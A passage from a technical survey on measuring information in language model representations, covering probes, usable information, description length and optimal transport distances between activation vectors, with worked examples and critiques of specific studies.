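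Models in the same family share training data and methods, so the 47 models are not independent tests. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations adjusted for the number of parameters, but newer models may also have better data and more training on preferences. In the Llama family, instruction-tuned models consistently had more preference information than models without this tuning. In the Gemma family, this held only for the latest generation. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but leave testing these uses to future work.

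### What "optimal" means

Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models approach optimal compression, which they judge by how close a model is to the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y). In a footnote, they say that this line is generally looser than the true information bottleneck bound, which may require more information about the input than about the target.

The ratio of a layer's information about the target Y to its information about the input X can be well below 1 even when the layer lies on the true bound, meaning that no layer with the same information about X has more about Y. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y agrees with it 90% of the time. A layer that copies X has 1 bit of information about X and 0.53 bits about Y. No layer can have more information about Y, so this one lies on the bound, with a ratio of 0.53. A noisy copy that agrees with X 70% of the time has 0.119 bits about X and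 0.075 bits about Y. It also lies on the bound, and its ratio is 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.64 for any layer in this example. The noisy copy therefore gets a higher ratio than the exact copy, although both are optimal and it has less information about Y.

The line is the true bound when the input determines the target, as with the four animals. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby state that otherwise the bound is a curve. The current token rarely determines the next one, so the bound should also be curved for language. In an appendix, Conklin and colleagues assume that it is straight until the layer has all the available information about the target. They could calculate a bound only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. Its flat part began at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the highest token-level complexity of any model was 0.15. The first number comes from token counts and the second from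 soft entropy, so they may not be comparable. Even if they are, the models could be far below the flat part and still be where the bound is curved.

If the label X covers only a short stretch of text, the line may not be a bound. The inequality I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T) requires T to depend on the target Y only through X, but a transformer's vector T also depends on text that X omits. Suppose X is the current token, which is always "the", and a word ten tokens earlier determines the next word, Y. Then X has no entropy, so I(X;T) is zero, but T can contain a lot of information about Y.

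Longer labels cause a different problem, because they can make the ratio 1 even for an untrained network. When nearly every quadgram occurs only once, each input or target label applies to a single vector. The average entropy within labels is then the same for X and Y, so the two mutual informations are equal. Conklin and colleagues found that models come closer to the line with longer n-grams, and that some quadgram estimates cross it, which they attribute to sparse data. They interpret the closeness as evidence that models compress contextual information more optimally. To separate this from the effect of sparse labels, they could shuffle the target labels or measure a network with random weights.

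The ratio can still be useful for comparing models on the same text with the same labels. At the token level, a higher ratio means that the vectors' directions vary more with the next token relative to how much they vary with the current one. Among the 47 models, those with higher ratios tend to have better benchmark scores. Calling a high ratio optimal compression would require the true bound for the full context, which Conklin and colleagues consider intractable to calculate for language.

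## Information about a concept that a simple predictor can extract

By the data processing inequality, no layer contains more Shannon information about a concept than the network's input does. Yet concepts often become easier for a simple predictor to extract in later layers. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), language models received prompts containing numerical scores, and a linear regression predicted each score from the vector of that score's token. Although the token already determines the score, the regression did poorly in early layers and reached an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.85 in late ones.

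Information about a concept can also become harder for a simple predictor to extract in later layers, a change that mutual information does not measure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that true and false statements are easiest to tell apart in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, where a linear classifier reached 94% accuracy at layer 12. In later layers, the information either disappears or takes a form that a linear classifier can't use.

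### A probe's loss as a lower bound

A probe is a classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a known property from representation vectors, while the network's own weights stay fixed. A classifier's usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(y|t), where q(y|t) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label y for the vector t. This average has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y\mid T)] = H(Y\mid T) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid T)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid T)\big)\big].$$

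H(Y | T) is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The KL term is the probe's own error and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(Y | T), and

$$I(T;Y)\;\ge\; H(Y)-\text{loss}.$$

A balanced binary label has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe's loss on held-out examples is 0.3 bits, the layer has at least 0.7 bits of information about the label. Most software reports cross-entropy in nats. A loss of 0.3 nats is 0.43 bits, so it guarantees only 0.57 bits of information about the label.

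Unlike saturated counts, which overestimate the information about a label, an imperfect probe underestimates it. This depends on measuring the probe's loss on held-out examples, because a large probe can memorise its training labels and bring its training loss close to zero on almost any layer. The held-out loss is still an average over a finite sample, so the estimate can by chance be slightly above the true value.

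Accuracy is a poor substitute for the loss. Suppose two probes are each right 90% of the time on a balanced binary label. One always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, so its average loss is 0.47 bits and the layer has at least 0.53 bits of information about the label. The other always gives its choice a probability of 0.999. Each of its mistakes has a loss of about 10 bits, which raises its average loss to 0.998 bits and leaves a lower bound of nearly zero.

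### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the best probe for estimating mutual information is the one with the lowest loss, however complex it is, because it gives the tightest bound. Many researchers instead prefer simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task by itself.

They then argue that a perfect probe would find exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar in BERT's vectors as in the sentence itself, because different inputs almost never produce the same vectors, as in the tanh networks of the previous section. The same would be true of a BERT with random weights, as long as it also gave different sentences different vectors.

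Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the problem. Pimentel and colleagues measure how much more information BERT's vector for a word carries about its part of speech than a fixed vector for that word, which ignores the rest of the sentence. With perfect probes, the difference is the information that the sentence adds once the word is known, so it depends on the language and not on BERT.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues on eleven languages show that real probes are far from perfect. In English, a word's part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, and a probe on the fixed vectors reduced it to 0.39. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with the fixed vectors, so BERT seemed to have less information about part of speech than a vector for the word alone. BERT can't actually have less, because its vector determines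 the word, so the probe must have failed to extract some of the information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they don't define a measure of ease.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the predictor part of the definition. The analyst first chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor receives either a vector or no input at all, and it gives a probability to every label. H_V(Y | T) is the lowest expected loss that the family can achieve with the vector, and H_V(Y) the lowest without it. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

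$$I_V(T\to Y)=H_V(Y)-H_V(Y\mid T).$$

The family V must also include predictors that ignore their input and always give the same probabilities. This condition ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

In this invented example, computation makes information usable. Units A and B are independent, each is on half the time, and the label is 1 when they differ. The next layer has two ReLU units, C with input A + B and D with input A + B − 1.

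| A | B | Label | C | D | C − 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both layers have 1 bit of mutual information with the label. In the first layer, no linear classifier can do better than assigning probability 1/2 to each label, so the usable information for linear classifiers is zero. In the second layer, C − 2D equals the label, so a linear classifier can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, and the usable information is 1 bit.

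Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which makes a message much easier to classify. They describe such gains as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes them more carefully, noting that the computation makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

When the predictors are linear regressions with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, usable information equals the best R² multiplied by the variance of the target. The rise in R² for the numerical scores above therefore means that the information usable by these linear predictors also rose.

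Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that depends on the complexity of the family of predictors, and for many families this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples. The proof doesn't help in choosing the family, and the choice can change the conclusion. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of reading a model's output token from its intermediate layers. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix directly to a layer, recovered the token only near the end, while a learned linear map with a constant term recovered it early. Someone who used only the logit lens could wrongly conclude that the early layers contain no information about the output.

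*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks usable information about the correct answer through the layers of a large language model on CounterFact, a dataset of facts paired with false alternatives. H_V(Y) is the same for every layer, so the study plots only the negative of the conditional term. One can also calculate usable information for a single example, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, and this value can be negative. For a balanced binary label, if the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4, the value is −1 bit, because the predictor would have given it 1/2 without the vector.

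### Control tasks

Even a linear probe can do well by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang measured this in ELMo, a recurrent language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). ELMo's layer 0 gives each word a vector that ignores context, and layers 1 and 2 add context. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it occurs. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for layer 1, in percentage points.

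| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and over 20 on the random ones. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on layer 1 because a probe can more easily identify the word from that layer's vectors.

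Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks penalise memorisation, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. A word's random tag is easier to learn from a vector that clearly identifies the word, so selectivity depends partly on the representation.

A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run (patching) would lead to the right answer. Patching succeeded more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the study shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and trained new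 probes on them. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected something beyond position.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Their online code works as follows:

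1. The sender and the receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its starting weights and its training algorithm.
2. The sender transmits the first n₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, for K classes.
3. Both sides train the same probe on these labels. The sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block, at a cost of −log₂ q(y|t) bits per label.
4. Both retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until the receiver has every label.

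With blocks that end at n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_S, and qᵢ for the probe trained on the first nᵢ labels, the total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}}\log_2 q_i(y_j\mid t_j).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 balanced binary labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. On layer A, the probe's loss is 0.4 bits per label in the second block and 0.3 in the third, so the total is 100 + 160 + 150 = 410 bits. On layer B, the probe learns more slowly, with losses of 0.9 and 0.3, and the total is 610 bits. Both layers give the same final bound on mutual information, 0.7 bits, but the probe needs fewer examples to reach it on layer A.

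The difference between the total code length and the loss of a probe trained on all the data can serve as a measure of how many bits it takes to learn the rule. If that loss is 0.3 bits per label in both cases, the labels take 300 bits, which leaves 110 bits for learning the rule from the first layer and 310 from the second. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this interpretation with a proof that the difference can put an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters. However, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code length depends on the learning algorithm. A layer's code length is therefore relative to how the probe is trained, much as its usable information is relative to a family of predictors.

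Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo with a large two-layer probe and the same kind of random tags as Hewitt and Liang. The lengths are in thousands of bits, and a code that treats all tags as equally likely would need about 5,100.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Length, real | Length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
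| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to send. Accuracy misranked the two tasks in eight of the ten probe settings at this layer, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. On a second part-of-speech dataset, encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with layer 1 of the trained model and 294,000 with layer 1 of the random version. The difference in accuracy was much less clear (97.8% against 95.7%). With layer 0 alone, the code took 462,000 bits, so randomly mixing in context shortened it by more than a third. A short code is therefore evidence of learning only if it is shorter than a random network's. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies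 the online code to gender information in more recent models.

### Floors, ceilings and a change of data

Usable information can fall because the representation got worse or because the data contain less to extract. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, distinguished these causes in small transformers with 3,300 to 794,000 parameters. The best possible predictions for the transformers' task are known, though these are not language models.

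Each transformer received results from several simulated studies of one effect and had to estimate the effect. Every result xᵢ came with its sampling variance σᵢ². The studies' true effects also varied, with a variance τ² that the transformer didn't see. To weight the studies correctly, it had to infer τ² from how widely the results scattered. Garg trained probes to predict the logarithm of the total weight, log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and compared their R² with two reference points. The floor is the best R² from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling is the best R² from the full input. He then switched to data in which sampling variance accounted for most of the scatter. These are the results for the largest model:

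| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score and the ceiling both fell by more than a third, but the share of the gap that the probe recovered, (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) on the original data, did not fall. Conditional probing, a method based on usable information, would have given a misleading answer here. It measures how much the representation improves a probe that already has the simple inputs. This gain dropped from 0.58 to 0.31, but it remained 0.95 of the gap available to linear predictors.

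The transformers' own estimates worsened much more. Their error rose from within 3% of an ideal estimator's to between 2.1 and 2.6 times as large. The ideal estimator is given τ², which is harder to infer from the new data, so some loss was unavoidable. The networks may also have used the information in their vectors less well, which a probe can't detect.

Garg also re-examined four influential claims about what probes find in language models: the locations of places, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and a user's demographic traits. Some of the claims held up when compared with a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained the results behind others. The 94% accuracy on true statements in Llama-3-8B is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a classifier could be using only the wording.

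### Information that the network does not use

Researchers fit a probe's weights to the labels. The network's next layer has different weights and may not use the information the probe extracts. If a unit encodes the label perfectly but all of its outgoing weights are zero, a probe can extract 1 bit of usable information that has no effect on the output.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes of transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets could decode the nesting depth, the most recent bracket still open, and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the directions that encoded depth and distance barely affected performance, while blocking attention to the most recent open bracket made it collapse. The two interventions differ, so their effects aren't directly comparable, but the first result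 alone shows that the network could do without information that a probe can easily decode.

Language models can also give a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one. *SemanticFold* (2026) shortened the sequence of hidden vectors inside two models and examined prompts that the models had answered correctly before the change but got wrong after it. A linear probe still recovered the right answer for 22 of 50 of these prompts in Qwen3-1.7B and 13 of 22 in SmolLM2. The study cautions that this doesn't show the models use the information. The probe may have picked up a pattern that only correlates with the answer.

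Evidence that a model uses the information a probe extracts requires an intervention, such as ablation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues that removes the directions a linear probe relies on and measures how much the model's performance changes.

A network's output can also depend on vectors from which a probe can barely predict it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the vectors of patches that contained objects could change the model's count, although a probe could barely read the total from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the total from these patches accurately, but changing them no longer affected the output. One likely reason for the middle-layer result is that each patch's vector contains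 information about its own object, which the network needs for counting, but the network has not yet computed the total there.

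## Transport distances between sets of activation vectors

A transport distance takes two sets of vectors, such as one layer's vectors before and after fine-tuning, and measures how far the first set has to move to become the second. It needs no labels, unlike a probe, which needs a label for every vector and so can only find a property that the researcher has already named. The same calculation can compare neurons from different networks or sets of ablation masks, but in this section the points are activation vectors or the activations of a single neuron.

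### A calculation with three animals

Suppose a layer with two units produces the vector (0, 0) for a cat, (2, 0) for a dog and (0, 3) for a sparrow. The next layer produces (2, 1) for the cat, (0, 1) for the dog and (0, 4) for the sparrow. Each layer's set has three vectors, each with weight 1/3. The cost matrix holds the squared distance from every vector in the first layer to every vector in the next.

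| | New cat (2, 1) | New dog (0, 1) | New sparrow (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cat (0, 0) | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Old dog (2, 0) | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Old sparrow (0, 3) | 8 | 4 | 1 |

With equal weights, some one-to-one matching is optimal, so we need to compare only six plans. The optimal matching moves the old cat to the new dog's position, the old dog to the new cat's and the old sparrow to the new sparrow's. Its average squared distance is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, and the 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of this, also 1.

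The network moved the cat's vector to the new cat's position and the dog's to the new dog's, at an average transport cost of (5 + 5 + 1)/3 = 3.67. The calculation doesn't use information about which input produced which vector, so it can use a lower-cost pairing, which reflects only the whole set's shift up by 1. Without that shift, the second layer would only have swapped the cat and the dog. The two sets would then be identical and the distance would be zero, although a classifier with fixed weights that told cats from dogs in the first layer would get both wrong in the second.

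This is the main weakness of transport distances as a description of what a layer does. Researchers who know the labels can compute separate distances for cats and for dogs. They can also compare the optimal pairing with the network's actual pairing, as a study of language models described below does.

The two layers must also use the same coordinates. Transformer layers do, because each one adds to the same residual stream. In many other networks, the first unit of one layer does not correspond to the first unit of the next, and reordering the units in one layer would change the distance.

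### Gaussian, Sinkhorn and sliced distances

For n vectors in each set, the cost matrix has n² entries, or 16 million for 4,000 vectors, and finding the best matching takes up to about n³ steps. Several other methods need less computation.

If both sets come from Gaussian distributions, with means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the distance has a closed form:

$$W_2^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

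The first term measures the shift in the mean, and the second measures the change in spread. In one dimension the formula is (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. For non-Gaussian distributions it gives a lower bound. For example, a variable that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian, so the formula gives zero, but the true distance is 0.64.

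The Sinkhorn algorithm instead makes the transport problem easier by rewarding plans that spread mass out. It minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\varepsilon H(\pi),$$

where C is the cost matrix, H(π) is the entropy of the coupling in nats, and the analyst chooses ε. The steps are:

1. Replace every cost C_ij with exp(−C_ij/ε), so that cheap moves get large numbers.
2. Multiply each row by whatever makes it sum to that point's weight.
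3. Do the same for each column. This disturbs the row sums, so repeat both steps until all the sums are right.

A smaller ε gives a more accurate plan but takes more repetitions. For n equally weighted points, the plan's transport cost exceeds the true minimum by at most ε log n, because log n is the most entropy a plan can gain over a one-to-one matching. Doubling all activations quadruples the costs in C, so the same ε blurs the plan more for layers whose activation vectors have smaller norms.

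The blur also means that a sample isn't at distance zero from itself. Take the points 0 and 1, with ε = 1. When Sinkhorn compares this set with itself, it moves 27% of each point's mass to the other point, at a cost of 0.27. The debiased version, called the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts half of each sample's cost against itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q),$$

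where OT_ε is the minimum of the Sinkhorn objective above. Identical samples now give zero. But if ε is very large, the divergence reduces to the squared distance between the two means, and all other differences disappear.

A sliced distance relies on optimal transport being easy in one dimension, where the best plan pairs the values of the two sets in sorted order, smallest with smallest. The analyst projects both sets onto a random direction, sorts the projections, computes the squared distance and averages over many directions. Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, multiplies this average by the number of dimensions D, because projecting onto a random direction keeps on average only 1/D of the squared distance between two points. The result is a lower bound on the exact squared distance, since the pairing can differ between directions, while a transport plan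 must use the same pairing for all of them.

| Method | Work for n vectors | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | up to about n³ | none for the given samples |
| Gaussian formula | n for the covariances, plus D³ | ignores everything except mean and covariance |
| Sinkhorn | n² per repetition | blur; excess cost of at most ε log n |
| Sinkhorn divergence | three Sinkhorn runs | zero for identical samples, but still depends on ε |
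| Sliced, times D | n log n per direction | lower bound, with random error from the choice of directions |

### Sampling error and the split-half baseline

Researchers usually want the distance between two distributions, but even an exact calculation gives only the distance between samples drawn from them. Two samples from the same distribution differ, so the distance between them is above zero. In d dimensions, this error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of vectors in each sample. Halving it takes about four times as many vectors in 2 dimensions and 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many in 16 dimensions.

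Language model activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two samples of 4,000 vectors from the same standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions are more than 35 apart, even though the true distance is zero. For comparison, the typical length of a single vector is about 28. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

Researchers can measure this error by splitting the vectors from a single layer into two random halves and computing the distance between them, then report that distance as a baseline. Each half should be as large as the samples in the main comparison, because smaller samples give larger distances. All the tokens from a document should go into the same half, because they resemble one another. If the distance is 40 between two layers and 38 between two halves of the same layer, there is little evidence that the layers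 differ.

Quemy used this baseline with 4,000 tokens per sample, after projecting the vectors onto 16 dimensions. He subtracted the baseline cost from the transport cost between layers and called a comparison unresolvable if the baseline exceeded 30% of that transport cost. He also ran the same procedure on moves that are optimal by construction, such as a plain shift, to see what value an optimal move would get. The projection makes the sampling error manageable but discards movement in the other dimensions. Between most layers, it kept only about a sixth to a half of the movement specific to individual tokens.

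### Does the cost follow a U-shape across layers?

At a 2025 hackathon, a team computed Sinkhorn costs between neighbouring layers of a trained transformer. The costs were high between the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end, while an untrained transformer had high and erratic costs throughout. The team interpreted the U-shape as three phases, in which the network encodes its input, refines it and decodes it into an output. The project was exploratory, and its write-up doesn't describe a sampling baseline or any rescaling of the vectors.

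A single token with a very long vector could produce the same U-shaped curve, though steady growth in vector length would not. If every vector grows by 10% per layer without changing direction, the squared cost rises by 21% per layer, or about 80-fold over 24 layers. But in many language models, the first token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 or more within a few layers and then stays long (see the section on eigenvalues). If one vector in 100 goes from length 1 to 1,000, it adds almost 10,000 to the average squared cost, while the other 99 together add about 1 if each moves by 1. The cost then stays low while that vector keeps its length, and rises again if it shrinks near the output or the other vectors grow there. The contrast with the untrained model doesn't rule this out, because the entropy dip that accompanies such a vector deepened during training in Pythia.

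Length is only part of the explanation for the last layer. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token's vector turns in a layer, using half of one minus the cosine of the angle between its old and new directions, which ignores length. In eight language models, this value was below 0.1 in most middle layers and tended to be much larger in the final layer. The jump grew during training. In Pythia 1B, the last layer's value exceeded the second-to-last layer's by 0.010 a fifth of the way through training and by 0.112 at the end.

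However, the jump may not be a useful decoding phase. Shibata and colleagues trained Llama-type models of three sizes with a penalty on late jumps, and these did better on downstream tasks than models trained without it.

*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) also reports a U-shape, but for the discrepancy between each layer's vectors and points spread evenly over a sphere. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, which is based on average similarities within and between two sets. In several language models, the discrepancy fell in the middle layers and rose later. A layer can move its vectors a long way and still leave them close to this fixed reference, so the result doesn't confirm that neighbouring layers are close to each other.

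### Comparing the network's pairing with the cheapest one

Quemy's study is a stronger test of layer-to-layer transport because it tracks which token each vector belongs to. He took two small language models, Pythia-160m with 12 layers and Pythia-410m with 24, and averaged each token's vectors over all its occurrences in Wikipedia text. He then divided the minimum transport cost between two layers by the cost of moving each token's vector from its position in the first layer to its actual position in the second. He calls this ratio efficiency.

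For the three animals, the efficiency is 1/3.67 = 0.27. A shift common to all tokens is always optimal and can hide how individual tokens move, so Quemy also computed the ratio after subtracting each layer's mean. The minimum transport cost for the animals is then zero and the network's is (4 + 4 + 0)/3 = 2.67, so the efficiency is zero, which exposes the swap.

The table gives results for Pythia-160m. The second column is the sampling baseline divided by the token-specific movement, which is the movement left after removing the common shift. The last column is the rank correlation between the components of the network's moves and those of the optimal moves.

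| Layers | Baseline ÷ movement | Efficiency | Value for an optimal move | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.09 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.59 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.92 | unresolvable | – | 0.38 |
| 10 to 11 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 11 to 12 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Sampling error can push the efficiency above 1. In both models, the transport cost of the network's moves matched the minimum, within a precision of 10% to 15%, wherever the comparison was resolvable, except at the last layer of Pythia-160m. Quemy writes that the network's cost there is 14% to 27% above the minimum, but those figures are shares of the network's own cost. Relative to the minimum, the excess is 16% to 37%.

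The first layer (first row) has an efficiency of about 1 but a rank correlation of only 0.41, so a near-optimal cost doesn't guarantee a near-optimal pairing. This may be because its starting points lie close together compared with the distance they travel, in which case every pairing costs about the same.

At the last layer, by contrast, tokens mostly went where the optimal plan would send them. Measured on a separate set of documents, the correlation rose during training from 0.64 to 0.86 at the last layer and fell from 0.52 to 0.37 at the first. In Pythia-410m, where the correlation at the last layer was 0.88, a linear map explained 90% of the token-specific movement. Averaging over contexts overstates the agreement for individual occurrences, whose correlation at the last layer of Pythia-160m was 0.74.

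These measurements also bear on the hackathon result. Between layers 4 and 7 of Pythia-160m, the sampling baseline was about two and a half to three times the token-specific movement, so a low, flat stretch in the middle of an uncorrected curve could consist largely of sampling error. At the last layer, the common shift accounted for 99% of the cost, and a difference of means would have measured that shift without optimal transport. In Pythia-410m, the token-specific movement was largest relative to the baseline between layers 5 and 6, rather than at either end. The measurements therefore give good support for large moves at the final layer, but not for a general three-phase pattern. Quemy's evidence is limited to two small models from one family, and only four of twelve steps between layers were resolvable in Pythia-160m and five of twenty-four in Pythia-410m.

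### Classes, responses and fine-tuned layers

Within a single layer, one can compare the vectors for two classes of input. A large distance means that the classes occupy different places, but the layer may still separate them when the distance is small. Suppose one unit outputs 0 for every cat and 0.1 for every dog, and hundreds of other units vary widely with the same distribution for both. The distance between the classes is only 0.1, and in a real sample the split-half baseline would be much larger, yet a linear probe could separate the classes perfectly.

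Transport is also convenient for comparing sets of different sizes. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) samples several responses to the same prompt and treats each as a set of token vectors from one layer. Each token has a weight of 1/20 in a 20-token response and 1/50 in a 50-token response, so the two can be compared without averaging away their token-level detail. The method then averages the Wasserstein distances between responses to measure how varied the model's possible answers are. A high value can reflect uncertainty, but two correct answers with different wording can also have distant token vectors.

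To measure how fine-tuning changes a layer, one can run the same inputs through the model before and after, then compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of activation vectors. Unlike the units of two separately trained networks, the layer's units still correspond, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights. An unchanged layer gives a distance of exactly zero, so the useful baseline is the distance between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. Each input has one vector from before and one from after, so the average distance within these pairs is easy to compute and should accompany the Wasserstein distance. If the average paired distance is large and the Wasserstein distance is near zero, fine-tuning has mainly changed which inputs produce which vectors.

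### A single neuron's distance from a Gaussian

With only one neuron, the problem of high dimension disappears. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) recorded each neuron's weighted sum over many tokens, rescaled the values to mean 0 and variance 1, and computed their 1-Wasserstein distance from a standard Gaussian:

$$W_1=\int_0^1\big|F^{-1}(z)-\Phi^{-1}(z)\big|\,dz.$$

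Here F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a fraction z of the neuron's sums lie, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the Gaussian. Most neurons had roughly Gaussian sums. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron scored 0.050 and a highly irregular one scored 0.524. For comparison, a neuron whose sum is −1 or 1 with equal probability would score 0.54.

Sawmya and colleagues call the high-scoring cases Wasserstein neurons and propose the score as a sign of entanglement, meaning that a neuron has to turn similar inputs into very different outputs. They measure this directly with mapping difficulty, which divides the difference between two outputs by the difference between the corresponding inputs and averages over pairs. The two measures correlate strongly in Pythia-1.4B, but part of the correlation may follow from the definitions. Mapping difficulty first divides the output differences by their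 median, which is small for a neuron that is nearly constant on most tokens and extreme on a few. Such a neuron is also far from Gaussian. If its sum took one value on 99% of tokens and a much higher one on the rest, it would score about 0.85, more than the neuron with two equal clusters. A high score therefore doesn't show that a neuron responds to several features.

There is better evidence that these neurons matter to the model. Sawmya and colleagues set most of the weights to zero in 3% of the neurons in every feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B. The model's text prediction worsened far more when they chose the neurons with the highest Wasserstein scores than when they chose neurons at random. It also worsened more than when they chose the neurons with the largest weights, means or variances.

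In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower intervention, replacing only negative sums with zero in the highest-scoring 1% of neurons in each layer. Negative sums can still affect the output because the activation functions in most current language models let some negative values through. To raise the model's prediction error by the same amount with low-scoring neurons, the researchers had to change about 20% of the neurons in Qwen3 8B, 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and 50% in Mistral 7B.

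With the overall damage matched in this way, changing the high-scoring neurons sharply reduced the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while changing the low-scoring ones left it largely intact. The pattern was reversed on eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the high-scoring neurons raised error rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the low-scoring ones. The high-scoring neurons are therefore unlikely to be simply more important for everything. Kong and colleagues also treat asymmetry and heavy tails as possible confounds, which is sensible because rare extreme values strongly affect the score.

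### Which features account for a distance

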